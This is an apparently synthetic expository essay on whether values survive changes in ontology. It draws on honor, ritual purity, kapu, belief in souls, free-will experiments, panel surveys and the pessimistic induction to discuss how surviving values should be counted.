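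On Berger's account, a new value replaced an old one, but Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, sees more continuity. "Dignity" used to mean high rank or office, such as that of a king or a bishop. Waldron thinks the modern idea keeps this meaning but extends the rank to everyone, so we are all owed something like the respect once due to nobles. He borrows the philosopher Gregory Vlastos's comparison of modern society to a caste society with only one caste, a very high one. For example, a captured knight could once hope for decent treatment that a common soldier could not, whereas the Geneva Conventions now forbid humiliating any prisoner.

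The nobleman's value seems to have survived if we look only at cases about dukes, and to have disappeared if we look only at cases about servants and ploughmen. Under his code, it was wrong to strike a duke, humiliate him in captivity or ignore him in affairs of state, and all of this is still wrong under the modern idea of dignity. But the same code let a master beat his servant and gave a ploughman no say in government, which are both wrong under the modern idea.

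Waldron concedes that some privileges change when everyone shares them. A lord's prerogative to be consulted about great affairs of state becomes an ordinary vote when everybody has it. Berger called honor "a demarcation line against inferiors", and a rank that everyone holds can't distinguish one person from another.

Appiah offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. He borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between the respect we owe people simply because they are human and the esteem we give them for doing something well. The first is dignity, and the second is what remains of honor. We can admire a great tennis player without thinking that anyone else deserves contempt. On this view honor has two successors, and a historian who looks for only one will overlook the other.

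Science is relevant to one part of this history. Waldron notes that human dignity can also mean the rank of all humans above other creatures in the great chain of being, and biologists discredited the chain. In *Created from Animals* (1990), the philosopher James Rachels argued that Darwin had thereby undermined the idea that human lives have special worth. Most people who accept evolution still value humans far above pigs, but they now point to language or moral choice instead of a place in the chain. If those reasons are good, this value was exposed and reinterpreted. Rachels thought they were not, because some animals have more of any such ability than some humans do.

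### An insult in a hallway

Honor hasn't vanished from modern societies either. Berger himself expected people to rediscover it, although not in its old form. Aase reports that recorded cases of slander and libel in Norway fell from 1962 until the mid-1980s, as one would expect if people were losing interest in honor, and then rose again. The rise coincided with immigration from non-Western countries, so an obvious explanation is that immigrants brought a concern for honor with them.

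Aase finds this inadequate because of Danish motorcycle clubs. The members grew up in ordinary Danish families, but the clubs compete for honor, sometimes violently. A club of "outlaw riders" that loses can sink to a "leisure club" and then to "family riders". A strong club defends its clubhouse without help from the police. Aase concludes that honor is a publicly recognised ability to defend oneself, and that it matters wherever people have no higher authority to appeal to. This would fit Wilson's complaint about the courts.

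Psychologists have offered a similar explanation for violence in the American South. According to *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), by Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, many early settlers were herders from the lawless borders of Britain. Thieves could drive off a herd, and law officers were far away, so a man needed a reputation for hitting back. The South still has more homicides among white men than the North, but only those that grow out of arguments and conflicts.

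To see whether the old norms persist, Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments on white male students from the North and the South at the University of Michigan. The first had 83 participants. As a student walked down a narrow hallway, an accomplice of the researchers who was working at a filing cabinet slammed the drawer, bumped him with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". A control group walked down the same hallway without the insult. Both groups then did several tasks, including finishing a story in which a man at a party tries to kiss somebody else's fiancée. In the second experiment, the researchers measured hormones.

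| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence of story ending (higher is more violent) | 2.30 | 1.40 | 1.73 | 2.05 |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In a further test, a large man walked down the middle of the hallway towards the student. Southerners who had not been insulted made way at about nine feet, but insulted ones kept going until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

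Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) compares these experiments with their description in a textbook that Nisbett co-wrote, and finds the original results much less clear-cut than the textbook suggests. Observers rated insulted southerners as angrier than insulted northerners, 3.05 against 2.34 on a seven-point scale, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The story result didn't recur in the second experiment, which used different scenarios. The hormone results only just reached significance, and only the hallway contest was a clear success.

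Several other measures showed no effect, including a test of whether students completed "gu_" as "gun" or "gum". Cohen and colleagues took this as a sign that the insult affected only matters of honor. That is reasonable, and they had made no prediction for the neutral tasks in the first experiment. But, as Replication Index objects, they didn't test whether the results that showed an effect differed significantly from those that didn't. The table is another reason for caution, since the insulted southerners wrote endings only slightly more violent than those of northerners who hadn't been insulted.

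Replication Index reported no known replication as of January 2019. In a later field experiment, insults made people who held strongly to honor norms angrier than people who didn't. This supports the general idea, but the experiment compared individuals with different norms, so it can't confirm the difference between regions.

Other evidence for southern honor comes from outside the laboratory. For *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from a fictitious job applicant who had killed someone in a conflict over honor. Southern and western companies replied with more understanding than northern ones. Pauline Grosjean's *A History of Violence* (2014) found more homicide by white offenders in southern counties where more Scots and Scots-Irish had settled by 1790. The persistence of southern honor is therefore fairly well supported, even if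 the hallway experiments are weak. But it isn't evidence that values survive scientific change, because learning a science such as chemistry would not give southerners a reason to tolerate insults.

### Dirt and disease

Ritual purity is a state that a person, food or place can lose through contact with something polluting, such as a corpse, and can often regain through washing, waiting or a rite. Purity rules might seem more open to scientific challenge than honor, because they appear to make claims about what contaminates what.

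The anthropologist Mary Douglas thought this appearance was misleading. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), she took up an old definition of dirt as matter out of place. Shoes aren't dirty in themselves, but they are dirty on the dining table. She argued that pollution rules defend a system of classification against things that don't fit. Leviticus allows Israelites to eat land animals that have split hooves and chew the cud. A pig has split hooves but doesn't chew the cud, so it belongs to no proper class. Water animals should have fins and scales, which rules out shellfish. Douglas later gave up much of this explanation, and in *Leviticus as Literature* (1999) she denied that the forbidden animals were considered abominable in themselves.

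Her criticism of the rival explanation doesn't depend on these details. That explanation, which she called *medical materialism*, borrowing a phrase from William James, treats purity rules as early hygiene and Moses as a sort of public health officer. This view is at least as old as Maimonides, a twelfth-century physician and rabbi who thought pork unwholesome. The idea became more plausible in 1860, when the pathologist Friedrich Zenker showed that people could catch trichinosis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, from infected pork.

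If medical materialism were correct, dietary law would be a good example of reinterpretation, because modern medicine would have found a better reason for rules that people already followed. One test of medical materialism is how far dietary law and modern medicine agree on which foods to avoid.

| Case | Jewish dietary law | Food hygiene |
|---|---|---|
| Well-cooked pork from an inspected herd | Forbids | Allows |
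| Fresh beef and cheese cooked together | Forbids | Allows |
| Chicken, correctly slaughtered and salted but undercooked | Allows | Forbids |
| An ox that died of disease | Forbids | Forbids |
| Correctly slaughtered beef, well cooked | Allows | Allows |

The rules agree on two cases in five. Adding vegetables to the list would raise that share, but only because both rules allow nearly all vegetables. Even the agreement about the ox is weak, because Deuteronomy forbids Israelites to eat an animal that has died naturally but lets them sell the carcass to a foreigner. A rule meant to prevent infection would probably forbid the sale too.

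Jewish law also contains real safety rules, and these could lapse when the danger passed. The ancient rabbis forbade people to drink water that had stood uncovered, in case a snake had left venom in it. The *Shulchan Aruch*, the standard sixteenth-century law code, permits such water because snakes were no longer common where its readers lived. The rule against pork has not lapsed, although inspection and cooking have removed most of the danger.

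How to code dietary law depends on who is keeping it. Orthodox Jews who believe that God gave the law count as never exposed. The Reform rabbis who met in Pittsburgh in 1885 had stopped believing that the dietary laws were binding revelation and dismissed them as the product of ideas foreign to the modern mind. They abandoned the value, probably more because of historical scholarship about the Bible than because of natural science. Someone who avoids pork "for health" but still refuses it when it is safe has relabelled the rule.

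Loyalty to the Jewish people can replace revelation as a reason to keep kosher better than health can. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, a third of secular Israeli Jews said they kept kosher at home. Some of them no doubt did so for convenience, or so that religious relatives could visit. But someone who keeps kosher to show that they belong to the Jewish people has a reason to avoid cheeseburgers and even pork that is safe to eat, since keeping kosher shows belonging only if they follow the same rules as everyone else. This reason supports nearly all the old dietary rules, and when people who no longer believe in revelation keep kosher because of it, the value counts as reinterpreted.

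### Purity after its abolition

Under untouchability, other Hindus treat members of certain castes, now usually called Dalits, as a source of pollution. They may bar Dalits from wells, temples and kitchens or give them separate cups. India's constitution abolished the practice in 1950. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit lawyer who chaired the constitution's drafting committee, had attacked caste as an injustice upheld by scripture.

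In 2011–12 the India Human Development Survey asked more than 42,000 households whether anyone at home practised untouchability. If they said no, it asked whether they would mind a Dalit entering their kitchen or using their utensils. About 27% said yes to either question. The share was 52% among Brahmins and ranged from 1% in West Bengal to 53% in Madhya Pradesh. These figures are probably too low, since saying yes meant admitting to something illegal. About 18% of Muslim households also said yes, although Islam has no doctrine of caste pollution, so the custom can evidently spread to people who don't hold the belief behind it.

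A modern education doesn't automatically undermine values tied to ritual purity. In *Where India Goes* (2017), Diane Coffey and Dean Spears describe villagers in northern India who own a latrine but prefer to defecate in the fields. They believe a latrine with a small pit pollutes the house, and Dalits have long been forced to empty such pits. Using the latrine is more hygienic, but a villager can accept that germs cause disease and still feel that a latrine defiles his home, because the two beliefs don't contradict each other.

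People who still believe in caste pollution were never exposed to the scientific change. Others have stopped believing in it, treat Dalits as equals and so have abandoned the value. Law, politics and crowded cities, where bus passengers can't check each other's caste, are more likely causes than biology.

### Is purity a separate kind of value?

Psychologists disagree about whether purity is a distinct part of morality, and the answer affects what a historian should count. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people in Brazil and Philadelphia about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Many condemned the acts even when they agreed that no one had suffered. Haidt later classed purity as one of the basic "foundations" of morality, linked to disgust and separate from concern about harm.

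Kurt Gray and colleagues think that people who condemn such acts do see harm in them, including harm to souls or to society. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022), they reviewed how researchers had used the word "purity" and found about nine meanings, from obeying God to avoiding disgusting food. They concluded that purity is too incoherent to be a separate moral domain. Earlier work by Gray suggested that the standard stories about impurity were stranger than the stories about harm.

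The best evidence for Haidt's side includes *Tainting the Soul*, a 2014 study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues. Americans in the study read fictional obituaries of people who had died by suicide. Their judgments that the suicide was wrong were correlated with disgust and with the thought that it had tainted the dead person's soul, but not with how much harm they saw in it. This was true whatever the readers' religious views.

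In Gray's view, purity rules depend partly on beliefs about what causes harm, so science could undermine them by showing that the harm doesn't occur. Haidt's view is that the rules draw on a feeling of disgust, which such evidence may hardly affect. That feeling might then outlast any particular rule and attach to something else, perhaps processed food. A historian would be wrong to record this as the survival of the rules in Leviticus, because only the disposition to feel disgust would have survived.

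### The king sits down with the women

Until 1819, Hawaiians lived under a system of sacred prohibitions called *kapu*, a word related to the English "taboo". Men and women could not eat together, and women could not eat pork, coconuts or most kinds of banana. People who broke a serious kapu could be put to death.

Kamehameha I, who had united the islands, died in May 1819. That November his son Liholiho, now Kamehameha II, gave a feast at Kailua, sat down at the women's table and began to eat. His mother, Keōpūolani, and Kaʻahumanu, another of his father's widows, had urged him to do it. The king then ordered the destruction of the temples and images, and the high priest supported him. The king's cousin Kekuaokalani took up arms for the old religion and died in battle in December. The first Christian missionaries, who had left Boston before the news could reach them, landed the following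 spring.

For four decades, Hawaiians had watched foreign sailors break kapu without any punishment from the gods, and some women had eaten with the sailors on board their ships. This was a kind of evidence, and it may have weakened people's belief, although no scientific revolution had reached Hawaiʻi. Politics mattered at least as much. Kaʻahumanu had become the most powerful person in the kingdom after the king, but kapu barred her from eating with him.

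Alasdair MacIntyre made the episode famous among moral philosophers in *After Virtue* (1981). He recalls that Captain Cook's sailors asked Polynesians why men and women couldn't eat together, and were told only that it was taboo. MacIntyre infers that the islanders no longer understood the word. Drawing on Douglas and the anthropologist Franz Steiner, he suggests that taboo rules once made sense within a wider set of beliefs. On this account, the rules looked arbitrary after those beliefs faded, so a king could abolish them easily. MacIntyre suspects that modern moral words such as "wrong" have also lost the beliefs that once made sense of them, much as Anscombe had argued about "ought", and he compares Nietzsche's role in Europe to that of Kamehameha II.

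This is doubtful as history. Sailors who spoke the language poorly could not easily find out what the islanders understood. Kapu was also closely tied to the power of gods and the rank of chiefs, and Kekuaokalani clearly thought it worth dying for. The old beliefs seem to have outlasted the rules among some Hawaiians. In 1824 the chief Kapiʻolani, a Christian convert, went to the volcano Kīlauea to defy the goddess Pele, which would have been pointless if nobody still feared her.

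The word "kapu" outlived its original meaning, as MacIntyre's argument requires, but with a more everyday use. On a sign in Hawaiʻi today, it usually means "keep out". Under the coding rules, this is relabelling in which only the word remains, so the old value counts as failed.

### Giving science the credit

Of six such customs, duelling, foot-binding and kapu have died out, while southern honor, Jewish dietary law and untouchability still have followers. This 50% survival rate is worthless as a measure of science's effect on values, whether it is used to credit science with ending three customs or to blame it for destroying traditions. In five of the six cases, most holders either never gave up the belief behind the custom or had no such belief to give up. Kapu, the exception, counts as a value that did not survive the collapse of its ontology, but it doesn't belong in a count of science's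 effects.

Among the values tied to honor and ritual purity, science most clearly tested the ranking of humans above other animals, which hardly anyone would think to list under honor. Most people who held this value kept it, though Rachels would say they were not justified in doing so.

Science may still have had a large indirect effect on these changes. Steamships and modern guns helped to inflict the defeats that made Kang Youwei ashamed of his country, and industry enriched the businessmen who saw no value in dueling. A history of the causes of moral change should include those effects. But the robustness claim is about how people's values respond when they learn that the world is not as they thought, and a Chinese official could see that China had lost the war without changing his beliefs about nature.

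## Were the surviving values ever put to the test?

Under the coding rules, a value counts as exposed only if its holders gave up the ontology it rested on. Historians often have to guess whether anyone did, because they have wills and sermons to work from but can't question the people who wrote them. Pollsters can ask living people what they believe, and psychologists can sometimes change those beliefs. Their results suggest that people seldom give up an ontology as completely as the rules assume. Someone can pass a physics exam, or take a monk's vows, and still make decisions based on an older picture of the world.

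### Why people don't crash

The 2012 thought experiment about the robot that crashed when its world model changed came with a suggested reason why humans don't. Our everyday model of the world contains a self, other people and inert matter, and treats all of them as basic. Our values apply to the things in that model. Selfishness is simple, for instance, because a selfish person only has to treat the object labelled "self" differently from the others. When we learn physics, we keep both the model and the values, and add some rules for consulting physics in particular situations. A nurse working out a dose of morphine may think about chemistry for a minute, then go back to thinking about a patient in pain.

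People learned that they were made of atoms, but they may have kept using the everyday model in their concern for one another. This would let them use physics without ever deciding which patterns of particles count as pain. If this suggestion is right, physics never tested that concern, so the story of persons and atoms isn't an example of survival.

The author doubted that the arrangement would work in a future where people could copy or merge their minds. It is already little help in deciding whether a fetus or a fish can feel pain, because the everyday model has no clear label for either.

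One reader objected that the everyday model already depends on the physical world. Light bounces off a collection of atoms and enters an eye, and the brain represents a person. That process turns physical states into everyday ones, as de Blanc's function $\phi$ does. On this view humans had a translation all along, and learned from physics only what they had been translating. This seems right about persons and coins, which we can see, but it doesn't help with a soul in purgatory, which people knew about only from doctrine.

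The author also thought that losing faith in God was at most a mild crisis, since a world of gods, people and matter isn't very different from one with only people and matter. Another reader's comment suggests why the loss could still be severe. Suppose a woman cares above all about pleasing God, and uses her other preferences only to break ties. Almost every choice might please or displease God a little, so her other preferences hardly ever decide anything. If she stops believing in God, they decide everything, so she may live quite differently even though her ontology has lost only one item.

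### Who has given up the soul?

Most Americans still believe in souls, although the defender of robustness said that we went on valuing people after giving up the immortal soul. *Spirituality Among Americans* (Alper, Rotolo and colleagues, 2023) reports that 83% of US adults said people have a soul or spirit in addition to their physical body. *Religious and spiritual beliefs* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports 86% in a later survey, including more than half of those with no religious affiliation. So at most 14% of American adults could have given up belief in the soul, and some of those will never have held it.

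Belief in an afterlife is less common but still widespread. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of adults who think there is definitely or probably life after death ranges from 85% in Indonesia to 38% in Sweden. Another Pew report covered people without a religion in 22 countries. Among them, 19% of those in Hungary and 65% of those in Peru believe in life after death, according to Aleteia's *Survey what those who don’t claim religion still believe* (2025).

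These answers are a rough guide to exposure. Some people who say they have a soul may mean only that they have a mind, although the words "in addition to" make that less likely. People can also believe in souls without basing their concern for others on that belief.

Sweden is more useful to defenders of robustness than the United States is. Most Swedes don't affirm an afterlife, yet they still care for the sick. This is good evidence that concern for other people doesn't depend on belief in an afterlife. It is weaker evidence that people reinterpret their values, because many Swedes grew up without the belief and had nothing to reinterpret.

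### Intuitions that science doesn't remove

If people keep their everyday model when they learn science, it should sometimes interfere with what they have learned. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested this in *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions* (2012). They asked adults with years of science education to judge statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Some statements had the same answer in science as in children's intuitive theories, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". Others had different answers, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". In all ten subjects tested, from astronomy to genetics, people were slower and less accurate when the answers differed, apparently because they still held the childhood theory and had to suppress it.

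Professional scientists, too, still seem to have to remind themselves not to explain nature by purposes. In a 2013 study by Deborah Kelemen and colleagues, physical scientists at leading American universities judged whether explanations such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" were true. They accepted more of the false ones when they had to answer quickly.

A slow answer doesn't show which theory someone uses to make moral decisions. *The Coexistence of Natural and Supernatural Explanations Across Cultures and Development* (2012), a review by Cristine Legare and colleagues, comes closer to showing this. It covers research on illness, death and the origin of species, and finds that the same people often give both natural and supernatural explanations for the same event. For example, some South Africans who knew that a virus causes AIDS also blamed witchcraft, reasoning that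 a witch could have put an infected partner in someone's path. They used the virus to explain how the person fell ill and witchcraft to explain why it was that person. Supernatural explanations often became more common with age. In such a community, even good biology teaching wouldn't put a duty to guard against witches to the test.

Even firm unbelievers may keep a religious intuition. Will Gervais and colleagues studied atheists in countries where few people are religious. They used a classic test based on the finding that people are quicker to call a side effect intentional if they disapprove of it. Bownds (2025) reports in *Belief in belief, like religion, is a cross-cultural human universal* that even these atheists showed an intuitive preference for religious belief over atheism. This preference is an attitude towards belief and doesn't show that the atheists secretly believe in God.

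### Monastics and the self

Buddhism teaches that there is no lasting self. Buddhist philosophers, and later the philosopher Derek Parfit, argued that anyone who accepted this should fear death less and care more about others. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing Tibetan monastics from two places in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans recruited online. They also asked 30 Tibetan Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should.

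First, 520 people rated how connected they would be to their future selves, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The monastics averaged 6, lay Tibetans 49 and Americans 79. The same people also rated how much they agreed that they had an essential core that never changed. Nearly 1,600 people then filled in a 31-item questionnaire on fear of death, with four items about the destruction of the self.

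Some groups were also asked to imagine that they and a stranger each had six months to live, and that they had a single dose of medicine that would extend their own life by six months. In each of ten questions, they chose whether to keep the dose or give it to the stranger, whose gain ranged from a month or less to more than five years. The last column of the table shows the share who kept the medicine every time.

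| Group | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Use "no self" to cope with death | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | – |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34% |
| Christian Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31% |
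| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | – |

The monastics denied the self most firmly, but they feared its destruction most and were the least generous. The abstract's claim that they feared death more than any other group is slightly overstated, because their total fear scores were about the same as most other groups' and only their fear of annihilation stood out.

Nichols and colleagues consider several explanations. The monastics may have been more honest about what they would do with the medicine, but there is no good reason to think all the other groups were less honest. The monastics may also have thought that a monastic's life does more good than a stranger's. A chance result is unlikely, since the fear scale and the medicine task gave consistent findings.

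Another possible explanation is that the monastics misread the fear scale, on which 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 "totally incorrect". The researchers reversed the scores so that high numbers meant more fear. Without the reversal, the monastics' average would be 2.26, almost the same as the scholars' ideal of 2.23. The match could be a coincidence, and a misreading wouldn't explain the medicine results, but the match is a reason to repeat the study with a simpler scale.

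Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics hadn't fully absorbed the doctrine. People who remember their first kiss feel that it happened to *them*, whatever they believe about selves. Tibetan philosophers similarly distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate sense of self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. No one in the study was a long-term meditator. Perhaps the doctrine had removed the monastics' confidence that they would persist from one life to the next, but not their sense of persisting within this one, so death would threaten the only self they still believed in. The monastics reported as much belief in an afterlife as other groups, but a Buddhist can expect a rebirth without expecting to be the person reborn.

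The Hindus' answers also show that professed beliefs can be unreliable. Two thirds of the Hindus ticked "There is no self that stays the same across time anyway" as a reason not to fear death, although as a group they strongly affirmed an unchanging core.

If the monastics kept an innate sense of self, their concern for their own survival was never fully exposed, even though their training aimed to remove that sense. A historian who had only the monastery's textbooks would have coded that concern as exposed. If the monastics had given up the self, the value survived without being reinterpreted, since their own scholars thought a good Buddhist should feel little fear for their own survival. The fear would then be like a fear of flying in someone who knows flying is safe. The study also compared different people at one time, so it can't show how anyone's fear changes as they learn the doctrine.

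### People who leave religion

Studies that begin with a change of belief can detect lost values as well as surviving ones. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren et al., 2021) compared current believers, former believers and people who had never been religious in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. Former believers should resemble the never religious if their values disappeared along with their religious identity, and current believers if their values survived completely. In two studies, with 3,071 and 1,626 participants, former believers differed from both groups and tended to fall between them. A third study, of more than 31,000 people, found that those who had left religion were still relatively likely to volunteer.

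An average that falls between the two groups is hard to interpret. It could mean that each former believer keeps about half of a religious outlook, or that half keep all of it and the rest keep none. Those who leave may also have been less devout to begin with.

The volunteering result has another explanation. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, points out that plenty of people who aren't religious volunteer. Volunteering can be part of anyone's identity, so it may resist change for reasons unrelated to religion, in which case leaving the church didn't test it.

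People also leave religion without giving up its account of what exists. Van Tongeren told the John Templeton Foundation that some Americans stopped calling themselves evangelicals after the 2016 election although they may still have believed in God. Others leave because they can't follow the rules, or feel no connection with a God they would like to believe in. If these people keep their religious values, that isn't evidence that the values would survive a change in belief. A better study would record what people believed about God and the afterlife before they left, and then follow only those whose beliefs changed.

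Even then, the change in ontology might be incomplete. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) report in *To Hell With the Devil* that negative religious beliefs can linger after people leave religion. Someone who has stopped going to church but still half expects to go to hell might still avoid sin out of fear of it.

### An hour without free will

Researchers can also try to change a belief in experiments. Some philosophers had warned that morality would suffer if people stopped believing in free will, and others had hoped that people would give up punishing for revenge. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had some people read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that argued against free will, while others read a Crick passage that didn't mention it. Those who read the argument against free will cheated more on a test.

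*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments of this kind, 95 of them unpublished. It measured effects with Hedges' $g$, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. An effect of −0.29 on belief in free will means that about 61% of the comparison group believed in free will more strongly than the average person who read the attack.

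| Outcome | Effect of weakening belief in free will ($g$) | After correcting for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Antisocial behavior and attitudes | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | 0.39 (not significant) | 0 |
| Conformity | 0.26 (not significant) | 0 |
| Punishment | −0.15 (not significant) | 0 |

The corrections adjust for a bias towards publishing striking results by estimating what a very large study would find. Small experiments found much larger effects on behavior than big ones, as one would expect if small studies rarely get published without a striking result. For antisocial behavior, the average effect was 0.50 in published experiments and 0.15 in unpublished ones, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

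The experiments are a weak test of whether values are robust, even though people's beliefs changed and their conduct apparently did not. The change in belief was small and wore off quickly. It was 0.38 when researchers measured it immediately, but 0.21 when people had done another task first. The readings also weakened belief in a mind separate from the body about as much as belief in free will, so even a clear effect on conduct would have been hard to attribute to weaker belief in free will alone.

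The experiments were also too small. Genschow and colleagues cite research suggesting that interventions change what people do about half as much as what they intend to do. If the same holds for beliefs, the effect on conduct would be about 0.15. An experiment needs roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. These experiments averaged about 90, which gives a chance of about one in six. Combining them helps, but it also combines their biases. The researchers say they have not ruled out an effect, and that repeated exposure over a longer time might have one.

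It is also doubtful that people's moral judgments rest on a general belief in free will. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest in *Not the free will worth looking for* that people don't use such a belief when they judge a wrongdoer. Someone deciding whether to blame a driver for a crash might ask if he meant to hit the other car or could have braked, and no passage from Crick would help answer those questions. On this view, arguments against free will never put blame to the test, and even a reader whom Crick completely convinced would go on blaming people as before. However, people who believe more strongly in free will also tend to favor retributive punishment, so the belief may matter to some people's judgments.

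### Changing minds or changing generations

A society's values can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different values replace them. Only people who change their minds can reinterpret a value. Researchers need to ask the same people the same questions repeatedly to separate the two processes.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used survey data from Americans who were each interviewed three times, about two years apart. Many people gave a different answer the second time, but they may have been in an odd mood or misread the question rather than changed their minds. The third answer helps distinguish these cases, because people who have really changed their minds should stick to the new answer, while those with a settled opinion should be as likely as not to return to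 the old one.

In three interviews, 2,259 people said whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them switched answers. If all the switches had been temporary, about 129 of them would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. So about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

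Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 40% of the 183 questions they analyzed, and no more than about 5% of people seemed to make a lasting change on any question. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) used a second method to compare whether settled opinions or lasting change better explained the answers to each question in each of three groups of participants. Settled opinions fitted better in 71% of cases and lasting change in 16%, and the rest were unclear. These results agree with earlier work by Vaisey and Omar Lizardo, who found that American opinion has changed mostly because newer generations have replaced older ones.

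All six questions about gay rights were exceptions, showing lasting change during years when the subject was constantly in the news. Religious behavior such as churchgoing showed lasting change in half of cases. So adults can change, including in ways that affect their values, but the surveys don't show whether a new ontology was the reason.

Four years is also a short time to look for changes of mind. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on longer surveys, which have found that major life events can change people's attitudes. The two sets of findings can be reconciled. If a different 1% of adults changed their minds on a question every two years, 25% would have done so within fifty years. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which analyzes 609 questions from five countries, also finds that change within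 individuals is common but usually small. In the United States it was less common among college graduates than among others, whereas one would expect it to be more common among graduates if education kept forcing adults to rethink their values.

Replacement alone can remove a value quickly. In a hypothetical town, everyone thinks it a duty to pray for the dead. Each decade 15% of the townspeople die and are replaced by the same number of young people, only one in five of whom accepts the duty. After fifty years 55% of the town still accepts it, and after a century 36%, although nobody has changed their mind. The old people kept both the duty and the belief in purgatory behind it, and most of the young never had either, so under the coding rules the value was never exposed, even though the town has largely lost it. Some of the decline in masses for the dead may have happened this way.

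Values can survive in the same way. A woman who believes that everyone has an immortal soul may teach her son to be kind to strangers. He may never believe in souls, and may teach his own daughter to be kind because strangers have feelings too. The family still values kindness, but nobody in it had to work out why to be kind after losing a belief in souls. Their history shows that people can teach the value without the old ontology, but not that someone can keep it while their own ontology changes.

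## What would a fair survival rate be?

Single examples like a family's kindness or a monk's fear of death can show that a value lasted, but not how often values last. To find that out, we have to count values, with rules about which to include. Philosophers of science have argued for more than forty years about a similar count, the number of successful scientific theories that turned out to be false. They have not agreed on a figure, but they have made or exposed most of the mistakes that someone counting values could make.

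### Twelve dead theories

Scientific realists believe that a theory that predicts things well is probably close to the truth, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981) responded in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* by listing twelve theories that were once successful but relied on things that, as far as we can tell, never existed. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, caloric, vital forces, and the ether that physicists thought carried light. One ether theory led to the surprising and correct prediction that a bright spot would appear at the center of a round disc's shadow.

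Laudan reckoned that for every successful past theory whose objects we still think exist, there were half a dozen whose objects we don't. Philosophers use the term *pessimistic induction* for the argument that these failures give us reason to doubt our own theories. The robustness claim about values is an optimistic induction, since it rests on an inference from past survival to future survival.

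Laudan also accused the realists, in effect, of survivorship bias. Anyone who thinks that successful theories have generally been about real things, he wrote, has studied only the more "whiggish" histories, which recount the past theories that resemble ours. Critics made the reverse complaint about him, and *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, by Mizrahi, collects several versions. Park objected that Laudan's list wasn't a random sample. Fahrbach pointed out that scientists had abandoned every theory on it more than a century ago, in a period that accounts for only about 5% of scientific work ever done.

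Both complaints can be right, because a list of failures is no better than a list of survivors for estimating how often values fail. Masses for the dead, duels and kapu would make a poor sample of values because people choose them as examples knowing how they ended. Such a list can refute the claim that values always survive, but not the claim that they usually do.

Laudan may have wanted only a refutation. *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi, 2005) sets out the argument as a reductio. If success is a reliable sign of truth, then most of our successful theories are true, so most past theories, which conflict with ours, are false. But many of those past theories were also successful, so success isn't a reliable sign of truth. This argument requires many counterexamples, but not a prediction of how many of our own theories will be overturned.

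Some realists tried to avoid counterexamples by limiting their claim to "mature" sciences. Laudan replied that they generally defined a mature science as one in which each theory agrees suitably with the theory it replaces, which makes counterexamples impossible. One of them, Krajewski, admitted this. People who count only lasting values as real ones also rule out counterexamples by definition.

### Ten seats and 240 departures

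In 2002 Marc Lange noticed that even a complete list of failures can mislead. Saatsi explains this *turnover fallacy* with a ten-seat company board whose membership has changed 240 times in ten years. A new member who concluded from this that most of the board would be gone within a year could be wrong, because all 240 changes could have happened in one seat while the other nine members stayed. In that case 240 of the 250 people who have served, or 96%, have left, yet on any given day nine of the ten members were people who served for the whole decade.

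The same thing can happen with values. Imagine a town that held ten values in 1700. Nine haven't changed since, but the town has replaced the tenth, its rules about mourning dress, 24 times. A historian who lists every value the town has held since 1700 will find 34, of which 24 (71%) have been abandoned. A historian who lists only the values held in 1700 will find that nine of the ten have lasted. Both figures are correct, but only the second helps someone predict what will happen to the values people hold now.

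Lange's remedy was to ask, for most past dates, how many of the theories accepted *at that date* were false. For values, this means drawing a *cohort*, a set of values listed at a starting date and followed forward.

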